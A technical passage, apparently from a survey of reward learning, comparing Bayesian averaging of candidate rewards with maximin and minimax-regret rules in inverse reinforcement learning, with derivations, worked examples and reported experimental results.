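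Averaging also preserves the guarantee for a single close reward. If every candidate is within ε of the true reward at every state-action pair, their weighted average is too, because its error is the weighted average of their errors. The optimal policy for the average reward therefore loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). The average can also be closer to the true reward than any of the candidates. If one of two equally weighted candidates overestimates the reward for the kitchen by 0.1 and the other underestimates it by 0.1, their average gives the correct reward for the kitchen.

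Averaging cancels errors only when they differ between candidates. If the errors at a pair were independent and of similar size, averaging n equally weighted candidates would shrink the typical error by a factor of about √n. But candidates learned from the same demonstrations tend to share errors. If the expert never enters the cupboard, for example, every candidate's reward for the cupboard comes from the same prior assumptions, and averaging doesn't remove any bias in those assumptions.

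### How a neutral-looking prior favours some policies

The average depends on the prior, which is hard to choose without knowledge of the task. Lazzati and Metelli study this problem for a learner that must carry an expert's behaviour over to a new environment, possibly with a limit on some cost. They compare "best-case" methods, which they consider too optimistic, with methods that guard against the worst feasible reward and methods that minimise the average loss. Guarding against the worst reward can be too cautious, and the resulting policy is generally hard to compute. They prefer to minimise the average loss, and show that this still means planning on the average reward when there is a cost limit. The proof above still holds because the limit rules out the same policies under every candidate reward.

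Ramachandran and Amir suggested that a learner with no prior knowledge use a uniform distribution over a cube, so each reward is equally likely to take any value between −R and R. Lazzati and Metelli proved that this distribution, though it looks neutral, can make some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any behaviour.

Their example has two rooms. In the first, the agent can stay or leave for the second. It can never return, but the second room offers two different actions. This gives four deterministic policies, and a neutral prior would make each optimal with probability 1/4. Consider the policy that stays in the first room and would take action 1 in the second. When the discount factor is close to 1, this policy is optimal if the reward for staying is higher than the reward for action 1, and the reward for action 1 is higher than the reward for action 2. Three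 independent draws fall in that order with probability 1/6. By the same reasoning, each policy that leaves the first room is optimal with probability 1/3. Under this prior, leaving is twice as likely to be optimal as staying, only because the second room offers two chances of a high reward.

The bias can be more extreme when rewards depend only on the state. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which one of four policies has zero probability under the prior. They also found the bias for noisy experts. However, if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the cube prior gives all deterministic policies of an optimal expert the same probability on average, though this is little help to a learner in one particular environment.

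Their corrected priors limit the values that rewards produce, not the rewards themselves. The recipe for an optimal expert builds each feasible reward from a value function V and a set of penalties A. For a fixed policy, this recipe is a linear map, so it scales every volume by the same factor, |det(I − γP)|, where I is the identity matrix and P holds the policy's transition probabilities between states. This factor differs between policies, so using the same ranges of V and A for every policy would give their feasible sets different volumes.

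Lazzati and Metelli cancel the factor |det(I − γP)| by letting the range of V depend on the policy. With n states, they limit every |V(s)| to a constant C times |det(I − γP)|^(−1/n). The volume of allowed value functions is proportional to the nth power of this limit, so it exactly offsets the factor. In the two-room example with γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.01 for policies that stay and 0.1 for policies that leave. The limits on |V(s)| are 10C and about 3.2C, so all four policies get equal weight. For noisy experts, the feasible sets of different policies are shifted copies of each other, so the same limits work for all of them if the limits are loose enough.

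These priors are unusual because they change with the environment and with the assumed model of the expert, so a prior that is neutral in the expert's environment may not be neutral in the new one. Lazzati and Metelli use them to give every policy equal weight, not to describe how nature draws rewards. Equal weighting is a substantive choice, because a learner with any knowledge of people would think some policies, such as walking into walls forever, much less likely than others.

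### The average reward in closed form

With the corrected priors, the average over the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid, has a simple formula. The allowed values of V are symmetric around zero, so V contributes nothing to the average. For an optimal expert, each penalty ranges evenly from zero to its limit, so it averages half the limit. The average reward is therefore zero for the expert's action and the same negative number for every other action. Shifting and rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0. In states that the expert never visits, each of the k actions has the same reward, 1/k, by symmetry.

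For noisy experts, V drops out in the same way, leaving only the term that depends on the expert's choice probabilities π(a|s). The table gives the centroids and the number of demonstrations that Lazzati and Metelli proved sufficient to estimate them.

| Model of the expert | Centroid, after rescaling | Sufficient number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for others, 1/k in unvisited states | ln(n/δ)/p |
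| Entropy-regularised | ln π(a\|s) | 16 ln²(4nk/δ)/(ε²mp) |
| Boltzmann | ln(π(a\|s)/maxₐ′ π(a′\|s)) | 33 ln²(8nk/δ)/(ε²mp) |

δ is the permitted probability of failure. Each state the expert can visit has some probability of being reached in one demonstration, and p is the smallest of these probabilities. For noisy experts, ε is the permitted error at any pair, and m is a lower bound on the probability of every action. For the optimal expert, n counts only the states it visits. The results require each demonstration to last at least as many steps as there are states.

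With 100 states, 5 actions, δ, p and m all equal to 0.05, and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 152 demonstrations for an optimal expert, 72 million for an entropy-regularised one and 168 million for a Boltzmann one. The first number is small because the learner sees an optimal deterministic expert's choice in a state the first time the expert visits it. With a noisy expert, the learner must estimate the probability of each action, and taking logarithms magnifies errors in the small probabilities. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and many fewer demonstrations may be enough in practice.

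More demonstrations bring the estimate closer to the centroid, which can still be far from the true reward. That distance does not matter in the expert's own environment, where Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning on the centroid is optimal under the true reward for all three models of the expert, provided the model used is correct. For noisy experts, the true reward differs from the centroid only in ways that do not change which policies are optimal.

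The centroid can fail when the environment changes. Suppose an optimal expert in the two-room house goes from the hall to the kitchen and stays there. The centroid then gives a reward of 1 for moving in the hall and 0 for staying there. If someone locks the kitchen door, a robot that plans on the centroid pushes at the door forever instead of cleaning the hall, just like a robot that plans on the shaped reward stored as a table.

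Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They used 10 × 10 grids with four movement actions and one for staying put. In the new environment, every movement action took the agent in the opposite direction, and some runs closed off certain cells. One expert walked right for a few steps and then stopped. The averaged policy went to cells where the expert had been and repeated the expert's actions there, although "right" now moved the agent left. It closely resembled a policy that Lazzati and Metelli built to match the expert's visits to state-action pairs as well as possible. The main difference was that the averaged policy treated all the expert's states equally, while the other gave more weight to those the expert visited often. Stochastic experts produced similar results.

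Repeating actions makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, but not if it wanted to reach a place on the right of the grid. The simulations compared behaviour without scoring it against a true reward, so they do not show how large the loss is. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already considered ln π(a|s) as a reward and showed that it can fail in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, but defend the reward as the choice with the smallest average loss when the learner has no other information.

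### Averaging with an approximate posterior

With an informative prior, the average reward has no closed formula, so the learner must compute the posterior. The difficulty of doing this long limited Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to small problems. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards and has to update the optimal policy whenever a step changes it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this repeated planning by estimating a distribution over optimal action values. Converting action values into rewards takes one step, whereas computing action values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. The paper's method, QVIRL, is the first of its kind to learn from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 in the Atari game Pong, compared with 20.0 for a strong method that does not estimate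 its uncertainty.

They also tested planning on the mean reward. On 100 random 8 × 8 grids, the learner saw five demonstrations of five steps each. It then planned to maximize either the return under the mean reward or, more cautiously, the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. The scores below are returns under the true reward, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 100.

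| Way of computing the posterior | Planning on the mean | Cautious planning |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (close to exact) | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL (an older approximation) | −22.2 | 36.7 |

With the nearly exact posterior, planning on the mean and planning cautiously did equally well, given standard errors of 1 to 2 points. With QVIRL, planning on the mean scored about 4 points higher. With AVRIL, planning on the mean did worse than acting at random, and cautious planning recovered part of the lost score. Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, compared with 90% for QVIRL. These results support averaging when the posterior is accurate, but suggest that averaging offers little protection when the posterior is wrong.

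### When other candidates outvote the true reward

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski argues that a weighted average of flawed rewards is also a flawed reward, and asks why it should be safe to optimise if its components are not. The average may differ in degree, being closer to the true reward and so able to withstand more optimisation before it fails.

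He also points out that a probability sets the rate at which the agent trades one candidate against another, rather than reserving a share of the outcome for each. Suppose an agent gives a probability of one half to a reward that counts paperclips and one half to a reward that counts staples. It might make an object that serves as either, if such an object takes few enough resources, but otherwise it will make whichever item is more efficient to produce and ignore the other. Demski estimates that the true reward needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration.

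A short derivation confirms this threshold. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, let the true reward r have weight w, and let q be the weighted average of the other candidates, so that

r̄ = w r + (1−w) q.

Let π\* be optimal for r and π̄ optimal for r̄. Under r̄, π̄ is worth at least as much as π\*:

w V_r(π̄) + (1−w) V_q(π̄) ≥ w V_r(π\*) + (1−w) V_q(π\*).

Moving the terms in r to one side gives

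w (V_r(π\*) − V_r(π̄)) ≤ (1−w) (V_q(π̄) − V_q(π\*)).

The bracket on the left is the loss. The bracket on the right is at most 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value. Dividing by w shows that the loss is at most

((1−w)/w) / (1−γ).

This limit is 11% of the largest possible value for w = 0.9 and 67% for w = 0.6. It reaches 100% at w = 0.5, so at that weight or below it rules out no loss. The general bound for close rewards is weaker here. The average differs from the true reward by at most 1−w at any pair, so that bound on the loss is 2(1−w)/(1−γ), or 20% and 80% of the maximum for the same two weights.

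No smaller bound holds in general, as an example with one state and two actions, a and b, shows. Suppose the true reward has weight w of at least one half and is (1−w)/w for a and 0 for b, while a single false candidate gives 0 for a and 1 for b. Both actions then have an average reward of 1−w. If the agent breaks the tie by always taking b, it loses (1−w)/w on every step, which equals the bound. When w is below one half, suppose instead that the true reward is 1 for a and 0 for b. The average is then w for a and 1−w for b, so the agent strictly prefers b and loses the full reward of 1 on every step.

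None of this contradicts the proof that averaging minimises the expected loss. If the true reward has a 40% chance of being the one that favours a, b is the better choice, and the agent will be right 60% of the time. Demski accepts that maximising the expectation is the best strategy when the true reward is in effect a draw from the agent's distribution, but he doubts that any distribution a designer can write down deserves that much trust.

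A bad prior also does more damage when the agent optimises harder. In the comments on the essay, Demski notes that plausible candidates mostly assign similar scores to plans that resemble those people have given feedback on. Their scores differ more for unfamiliar plans, of which there are many more. A powerful search is therefore likely to find an unfamiliar plan that scores extremely high under several candidates and terribly under another plausible one. If the candidates that score it highly have enough weight, the agent carries the plan out.

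### Diminishing returns and overlap

Armstrong had argued that an agent can avoid Goodhart problems by properly representing its uncertainty about what people want. He says in reply to Demski's essay that the one-half threshold applies only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. He expects human values to depend on several things at once and to fall steeply if any one of them disappears. An agent that knows this would expect even the average reward to drop a lot if it left any plausible candidate with no resources.

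Averaging can protect the true goal much better when rewards have diminishing returns. Suppose an agent divides a budget between two goals, with a weight of 0.4 on the true goal and 0.6 on the false one. If each goal's reward is proportional to its share of the budget, the agent spends everything on the false goal. If each reward grows with the square root of the share, the agent maximises 0.4√x + 0.6√(1−x), where x is the true goal's share. The best x is 0.31, and the true goal's reward is 55% of its maximum. The protection weakens as the true goal's weight falls. With a weight of 0.1, the true goal gets about 1% of the budget, and its reward is 11% of its maximum.

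This protection depends on the candidate rewards themselves having diminishing returns. In an MDP, the states must also record what the agent has already achieved, because otherwise a policy's value is a sum of fixed rewards for each visit to a state. Armstrong accepts that the designer has to supply this kind of information. Demski agrees that further assumptions are necessary, but is reluctant to make assumptions about resources.

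He mentions that an agent could instead maximise the product of the candidates' values, each raised to the power of its weight. Since a single zero makes the whole product zero, such an agent never leaves one candidate with zero value to benefit the others. In the budget example with proportional rewards, it would give the true goal exactly 40% of the budget. But the product is not linear in the rewards, so the agent cannot find its policy by planning on one average reward. The result also depends on which outcome counts as zero for each candidate.

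Demski prefers to start from the overlap between candidate rewards. Candidates have substantial weight because they explain the same data, so it should be hard to satisfy some while failing others completely. He suggests defining overlap formally, though he suspects that it will not be enough.

The derivation of the weight bound supplies one possible definition. Let κ be the loss of the truly optimal policy π\* under q, the average of the false candidates. Then V_q(π̄) − V_q(π\*) is at most κ, because no policy can beat π\* by more than that under q. The agent's loss is therefore at most

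((1−w)/w) κ.

If κ is 5% of the largest possible value, the loss under a true reward with a weight of only 0.2 is at most 20% of that value. Without the overlap, the bound would be vacuous at that weight.

An optimal expert's policy is optimal under every feasible reward in the expert's own environment. The overlap there is complete, so κ is zero and even a tiny weight on the true reward is enough. In a new environment, the candidates can recommend different policies, and κ may be large. The overlap is therefore most reliable in the expert's own environment, where the learner could simply have copied the expert.

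### When the true reward is missing

The weight bound assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward is among the candidates. If the true reward is missing, its weight w is zero and the bound is infinite. The bound of 2ε/(1−γ) does not need this assumption, but it requires every candidate to be close to the true reward.

The two bounds combine into one that is more useful in practice. Let W be the total probability of all candidates within ε of the true reward. Their average is also within ε of it, and acts as a single candidate with weight W. Applying the weight bound to this combined candidate, and adding the cost of its distance from the truth, limits the loss to

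((1−W)/W + 2ε) / (1−γ).

With W = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, the limit is about 15% of the largest possible value. This form also covers continuous posteriors, such as those of Bajgar and colleagues, which give each individual reward zero probability. The learner needs to put most of its probability near the true reward, but its candidates don't have to include that exact reward.

Updating on evidence does not guarantee this. Demski warns that without realizability, a Bayesian learner's beliefs may oscillate forever as evidence comes in. He prefers calibrated learning, in which the learner corrects any systematic gap between its estimates and the outcomes. For example, if options it rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it rates such options lower in future. A calibrated learner can still be wrong about extreme options that it has rarely encountered.

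Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary and proposes to secure it by defining a person's values as whatever a specified process constructs from observations of that person and explicit assumptions about how behaviour relates to values. The correct answer is then one of the process's possible outputs, as long as the designer starts with a large enough set of possible values. Demski replies that designers may have to manage without such a large set, and that people do not exactly have a utility function. Armstrong's definition also shifts some of the risk to the process's assumptions. If they are wrong, the agent can be right about the constructed values and still do things that the person would reject.

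### Candidates on different scales

Averaging has another difficulty, even when the true reward is among the candidates and has a large weight. Multiplying a candidate by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal for that candidate, but it can change which are optimal for the average. For example, doubling the robot's reward B would raise its reward for cleaning the hall from 0.8 to 1.6. The average reward for the hall would then rise from 0.44 to 0.76, and the robot would stay in the hall. Shifts and potential shaping do not cause this problem as long as the environment stays fixed.

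One remedy is to put all the candidates on a common scale first, but there are several reasonable ways to do this. The table shows the results of three of them for rewards A and B, again with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Scale for each candidate | Value of going to the kitchen | Value of staying in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards as first given | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Largest reward equals 1 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
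| Rewards add up to 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Best policy worth 10, worst worth 0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

The robot goes to the hall if the rewards are scaled to add up to 1, and to the kitchen under the other scales. Demonstrations from an optimal expert cannot show which scale is right, because the expert behaves the same way under all of them.

Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to 1, and note that anyone who uses another scale must adjust the limits on the demonstrators' losses to match. When they fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic tasks, they reported how often the learned model preferred the best answer to a slightly worse one. They chose this measure partly because the size of a loss depends on the scale of the reward.

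A larger reward makes a noisy expert's choices more consistent, so the learner can infer the reward's scale from those choices, but only in proportion to the noise parameter it assumes. If every candidate comes from the same expert under the same assumption, changing the parameter rescales them all equally and the average recommends the same policy. If the candidates come from different experts or noise models, the assumptions about noise affect how much each one counts. Doubling the noise parameter used to infer one candidate changes its influence on the average as much as doubling its probability would.

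## The case for guarding against the worst candidate

Averaging needs a probability for each candidate reward, and it can choose a very bad policy when those probabilities are inaccurate. Two rules from decision theory don't need probabilities. Under maximin, the agent chooses the policy whose lowest value over the candidates is highest. Under minimax regret, it chooses the policy whose largest loss over the candidates is smallest. Each rule gives a guarantee that holds whichever candidate is the true reward, even if that candidate seemed unlikely.

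*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), which deals with choosing sequences of treatments from imperfect data, gives the main argument for maximin. A learner works with a set of possibilities to avoid assumptions that the data cannot support, and putting a prior over that set reintroduces such an assumption. The cube prior shows how easily this happens, because it looks neutral but favours some policies.

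### Three rules and three different choices

Suppose an agent has three policies and two equally likely candidate rewards.

| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Average value | Lowest value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 4 |

The best achievable values are 14 under reward 1 and 5 under reward 2, so C loses 4 under the first and 2 under the second. An agent that maximises expected value picks A, one that uses maximin picks B, and one that uses minimax regret picks C.

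B guarantees 1 more than C but earns 6 less if reward 1 is correct. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret because it penalises a policy under a given reward only if some other policy would have done better under that reward. It also gives a simple guarantee that if the chosen policy's largest loss is 4, no other policy can beat it by more than 4, whatever the true reward. They credit the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

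Another advantage of minimax regret in inverse reinforcement learning is that adding a constant to a reward does not change the policy it recommends. Such a constant cannot be inferred from behaviour, but it can change the maximin policy. If every policy were worth 5 more under reward 2, the lowest values would be 5 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C, and maximin would switch from B to C. The losses would stay the same, so minimax regret would still recommend C. Potential shaping also leaves the losses unchanged.

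However, minimax regret can depend on policies that the agent does not choose. Suppose a fourth policy, D, is worth 0 under reward 1 and 16 under reward 2. The largest losses are then 16 for A, 11 for B, 13 for C and 14 for D. The agent now picks B over C, although their values have not changed. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* objects to this dependence because it prevents the step-by-step calculation that works for maximin in that setting.

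### The game against an adversary

Either rule amounts to a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an imaginary adversary then chooses the candidate reward that hurts the agent most. The agent can often improve its guarantee with a lottery over policies, in which it draws one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. The adversary knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

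For minimax regret, suppose the agent picks A with probability p and C otherwise. Its expected loss is 4(1−p) under reward 1 and 2 + 3p under reward 2. These are equal at p = 2/7, where the loss is 20/7, or about 2.86, whereas always picking C can lose 4. For maximin, suppose the agent picks C with probability q and B otherwise. Its expected value is 4 + 6q under reward 1 and 5 − 2q under reward 2. Both equal 4.75 at q = 1/8, whereas always picking B guarantees 4.

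No lottery does better, because the adversary can randomise too. If it picks reward 1 with probability 3/7, A and C each lose 20/7 on average and B loses 30/7, so every lottery loses at least 20/7. In the maximin game, the adversary picks reward 1 with probability 1/4. B and C are then worth 4.75 on average and A only 3.5, so no lottery can guarantee more than 4.75. John von Neumann's minmax theorem says that the two players' best guarantees are always equal in such games.

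The adversary's probabilities also form a prior. If reward 1 has probability 3/7, A and C tie for the highest expected value, so the agent's lottery over them is optimal for an ordinary Bayesian with that prior. An agent that follows a worst-case rule therefore acts on the prior least favourable to it. Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody has to believe this prior, since the guarantee holds for every prior.

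The guarantee is an average over draws from the lottery. Under the minimax regret lottery, the agent follows A two times in seven, and it loses 5 on those draws if reward 2 is correct. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, proves that maximin does not need a lottery over whole policies. If the set of rewards is closed and bounded, some policy that randomises its action in each state achieves the best possible guarantee, although which policy does so can depend on the starting state. Randomising is useful when the candidates disagree about which option is better. For a single treatment, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that minimax regret recommends a definite choice if the treatment certainly helps or certainly harms, and a random choice otherwise.

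Both rules also preserve the guarantee for close rewards. Suppose every candidate is within ε of the true reward, which need not be a candidate itself. Let π be the maximin policy, π\* the truly optimal policy, and j the candidate under which π\* has its lowest value. Then

Vⱼ(π) ≥ minᵢ Vᵢ(π) ≥ minᵢ Vᵢ(π\*) = Vⱼ(π\*).

So π is at least as good as π\* under a reward that is within ε of the truth, and the three-term decomposition used for a single learned reward limits π's loss to 2ε/(1−γ). For minimax regret, let j be the candidate under which π\* has its largest loss. Under j, the chosen policy loses no more than π\* does, so the same limit applies. The proof requires every candidate to be within ε of the truth, because j could be any of them.

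### Solving the game when rewards depend on features

Most problems have too many policies and rewards to list. The game becomes manageable if every reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its contact with other cars. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, so the agent in effect chooses the totals and the adversary chooses the weights.

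Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used this idea to learn from an expert who may be far from optimal. Their agent maximises the difference between its own value and the expert's, while the adversary chooses the reward weights to minimise it. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the designer has to know for each feature whether more of it is better. The agent can always guarantee a difference of at least zero. It could do so if the adversary chose the weights first, because the optimal policy for those weights would be at least as good as the expert's, and the minmax theorem shows that the guarantee is the same whoever moves first.

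Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then lowers the relative weight of features on which that policy compares well with the expert's, so that the next policy must improve on the others. It outputs a lottery that picks each round's policy with equal probability. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Assuming exact planning and exact estimates, their formula gives about 9,300 rounds for 10 features and about 28,000 for 1,000 features to bring the shortfall below 10% of the highest possible value.

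They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which matches the expert's feature totals, in a simulation of a three-lane highway.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, and Abbeel and Ng's copy | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's agent, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert, and Abbeel and Ng's copy | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
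| Syed and Schapire's agent, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's agent, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

With no expert, the game reduces to plain maximin. The agent can improve on bad experts because the features already encode that collisions are bad and speed is good. If the designer is unsure of a feature's direction, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces the guaranteed improvement to zero, and the agent imitates the expert. *Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* applies a similar method to question answering, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rewards.

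In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) use the expert only to decide which rewards are candidates. Reward weights lie between −1 and 1, and a reward is a candidate if the expert's value under it is within a chosen amount ε of the best possible value. In their example, the expert takes the top of two routes, which is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are candidates. An agent that must do at least as well as the expert under every candidate has to take the top route, but a maximin agent takes the bottom one because it guarantees 90 instead of 70.

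The maximin problem can provably be solved exactly in polynomial time, using an ordinary planner as a subroutine. To test whether a set of reward weights is a candidate, the algorithm plans with those weights and checks whether the resulting policy beats the expert by more than ε under them. If it does, the algorithm rejects the weights and gains an inequality that every real candidate must satisfy, which narrows the search.

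The exact method is slow, so Huang and colleagues also give a faster one that plays the game repeatedly. In each round, the agent plans for the sum of all the weights the adversary has chosen so far, plus a random perturbation. The adversary chooses the candidate weights that are worst for the agent's past policies, also with a perturbation. The result is again a lottery over the policies from all rounds. With k features and T rounds, its guaranteed value falls short of the best possible by at most

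k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T,

with probability at least 1−2ξ. Halving this limit takes four times as many rounds. In practice the method was much faster than the formula suggests: on a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, or about 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

Their main experiment tested how the agent handles terrain the expert never encountered. The expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also contained a fifth. Over 100 runs, the maximin agent avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. An agent that assigned a random penalty to the fifth type sometimes crossed it. When one move in ten went in a random direction, the maximin agent kept further away from the new terrain but occasionally ended up on it. The experiment shows that the method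 is cautious, but does not measure how much caution hurts performance when the new terrain is harmless.

A second experiment suggests how to reduce that drawback. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar zone on either side of the centre. One expert had learned in a setting with only the left zone, which carried a penalty, and another in a setting with only the right zone, which carried a bonus. When the agent learned from only the first expert, it avoided both zones. When it also learned from the second, it moved further to the right, because the second expert's behaviour ruled out rewards under which the right zone was harmful.

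### Computing minimax regret

Both rules are easy to apply when the list of candidates is short. The agent finds the best value under each candidate and then solves one linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Minimax regret becomes much harder to apply when the candidates fill a region, such as all rewards between given upper and lower limits.

For maximin, finding the worst reward for a given policy is still a linear program. For minimax regret, the adversary chooses both a reward and a better policy to compare the agent with, and the loss depends on the product of the two. The largest loss occurs at a corner of the region, but limits on 50 separate rewards produce 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a quadrillion. According to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012), Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm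 solves every case efficiently. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves similar hardness results for uncertain transitions.

Regan and Boutilier reduce the work by adding the adversary's options gradually. Their algorithm finds the best policy against a few reward-policy pairs, then searches for the pair that gives the current policy its largest loss, adds it to the list and repeats. The search takes the most computation, and they could run it exactly only on small problems. A faster approximation was off by well under 10% on average.

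They also used minimax regret to choose questions for a person about whether the reward for a given state-action pair was above a certain number. The algorithm favoured pairs whose rewards were uncertain and that either the agent's policy or the adversary's comparison policy visited often. On 20 random MDPs with 50 rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the total width of the uncertainty intervals was still 68% of the original. In a server-management problem with 900 rewards, the loss was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards. The maximin version's questions covered about 68% of them. After the first few questions on the random MDPs, minimax regret even produced policies with higher guaranteed values than maximin, because its questions were more informative.

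Another way to save work is to consider only nondominated policies, which are strictly best for at least one allowed reward. All three policies in the example qualify if the agent also allows mixtures of the two rewards, because C is best when reward 1 has a weight between 1/4 and 3/7. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), Regan and Boutilier found that a small subset of these policies approximates minimax regret very closely. The full set is often too large to be useful, so they later developed a way to add and remove policies while asking questions, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. Oh and Kim sped up the search for nondominated policies by orders of magnitude by moving between neighbouring regions of reward space, each with a different best policy. These methods make many problems practical, but the number of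 nondominated policies can still grow very quickly.

### Choosing a limit on the rewards

A worst-case rule also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because every policy's worst-case loss can be infinite over an unbounded feasible set. The choice of limit matters as much for a worst-case rule as the choice of scale does for averaging. Suppose the learner rescales the two rewards in the example so that the best policy under each is worth 10. A, B and C are then worth 10, 2.9 and 7.1 under reward 1, and 0, 10 and 6 under reward 2. C is now the best choice under expected value, maximin and minimax regret.

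A limit can also admit rewards that carry no information. The test used by Huang and colleagues accepts the zero reward, because every policy is worth zero under it and so none beats the expert. No policy can then guarantee more than zero, so if the agent can avoid all the features by doing nothing, doing nothing is a maximin policy. Minimax regret does not have this problem, because every policy has zero regret under the zero reward.

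Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine a similar test with minimax regret. They assume that a task divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and call a reward aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. The reward that best fits the demonstrations may not be aligned, so their method, PAGAR, keeps all rewards under which no policy beats the expert by more than a chosen amount. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over this set.

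PAGAR trains two policies and a reward function together. One policy, the antagonist, learns to maximize the current reward. Training adjusts the reward function to widen the performance gap between the antagonist and the other policy, the protagonist, with a penalty if the reward function stops fitting the demonstrations. The protagonist then learns to close the gap.

Zhou and Li proved that the minimax-regret policy is acceptable under two main conditions. The aligned rewards must distinguish good policies clearly enough, and some policy close to the demonstrations must lose little under every candidate reward, including the misaligned ones. A learner cannot check these conditions because it does not know which rewards are aligned. Zhou and Li therefore treat the size of the candidate set as something to adjust by trial and error, starting small. They warn against removing the limit on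 its size, since no policy can do well under every possible reward.

Zhou and Li tested PAGAR in mazes where the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. With either ten demonstrations or one, PAGAR learned good policies with less practice than the standard methods it built on. It also outperformed them when the demonstrations came from one maze and the agent trained in three others. Zhou and Li then added PAGAR to RECOIL, which learns from stored data without trying out new behaviour, and tested the combination on simulated robots. The scores below are averages over four runs.

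| Robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.9 ± 2.7 | 111.2 ± 0.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 80.8 ± 17.6 | 92.9 ± 0.1 |
| Walker | 108.4 ± 0.0 | 108.4 ± 0.1 |
| Ant | 113.3 ± 2.8 | 121.0 ± 5.9 |

These results suggest that training against many rewards can help in practice. They are weaker evidence for the worst-case guarantee, because neural networks solve the game only approximately and each score measures performance under a single known reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies worst-case regret to the learned rewards used to train language models.

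### When one absurd candidate decides the policy

Worst-case rules ignore probabilities, so a single very unlikely candidate can determine what the agent does. The example could include a third reward, with a probability of 1%, under which A, B and C are worth −20, −21 and −21. Every policy would then have its lowest value under the third reward, so maximin would select A, and the two likely rewards would no longer affect its choice. Minimax regret would still select C, because no policy loses more than 1 under the third reward.

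Minimax regret is vulnerable to a different kind of candidate, one with very high stakes. If the policies are worth 0, 100 and 0 under the third reward, A and C could each lose 100. The agent then picks B, whose largest loss is 10. Even if the agent can randomise between policies, it picks B with probability 10/11. An agent that maximises expected value would still choose A in both cases.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that guarding against the worst candidate reward produces overly conservative behaviour. Their examples include a robot that refuses to cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava, and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Whether such caution is excessive depends on the stakes. They consider it reasonable for a car to treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but less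 reasonable for a vacuum cleaner to avoid an unknown pattern on the carpet.

One reply is to drop every candidate with a probability below a cutoff such as 2%, which would remove the third reward in both examples. But the learner then needs probabilities, which worst-case rules were supposed to avoid, and it has no protection if the true reward's probability is just below the cutoff.

A second option is to maximise a quantile, such as the value that a policy reaches or exceeds under 95% of the candidates by probability. The worst 5% then cannot dictate the policy, but they also have no influence, however catastrophic the policy would be under them. Brown and colleagues note that optimising a quantile is also NP-hard. They use the average over the worst 5% instead, known as conditional value at risk, which takes account of how bad those outcomes are and requires only a linear program. Their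 method, BROIL, maximises

λ × (average value) + (1−λ) × (average over the worst cases),

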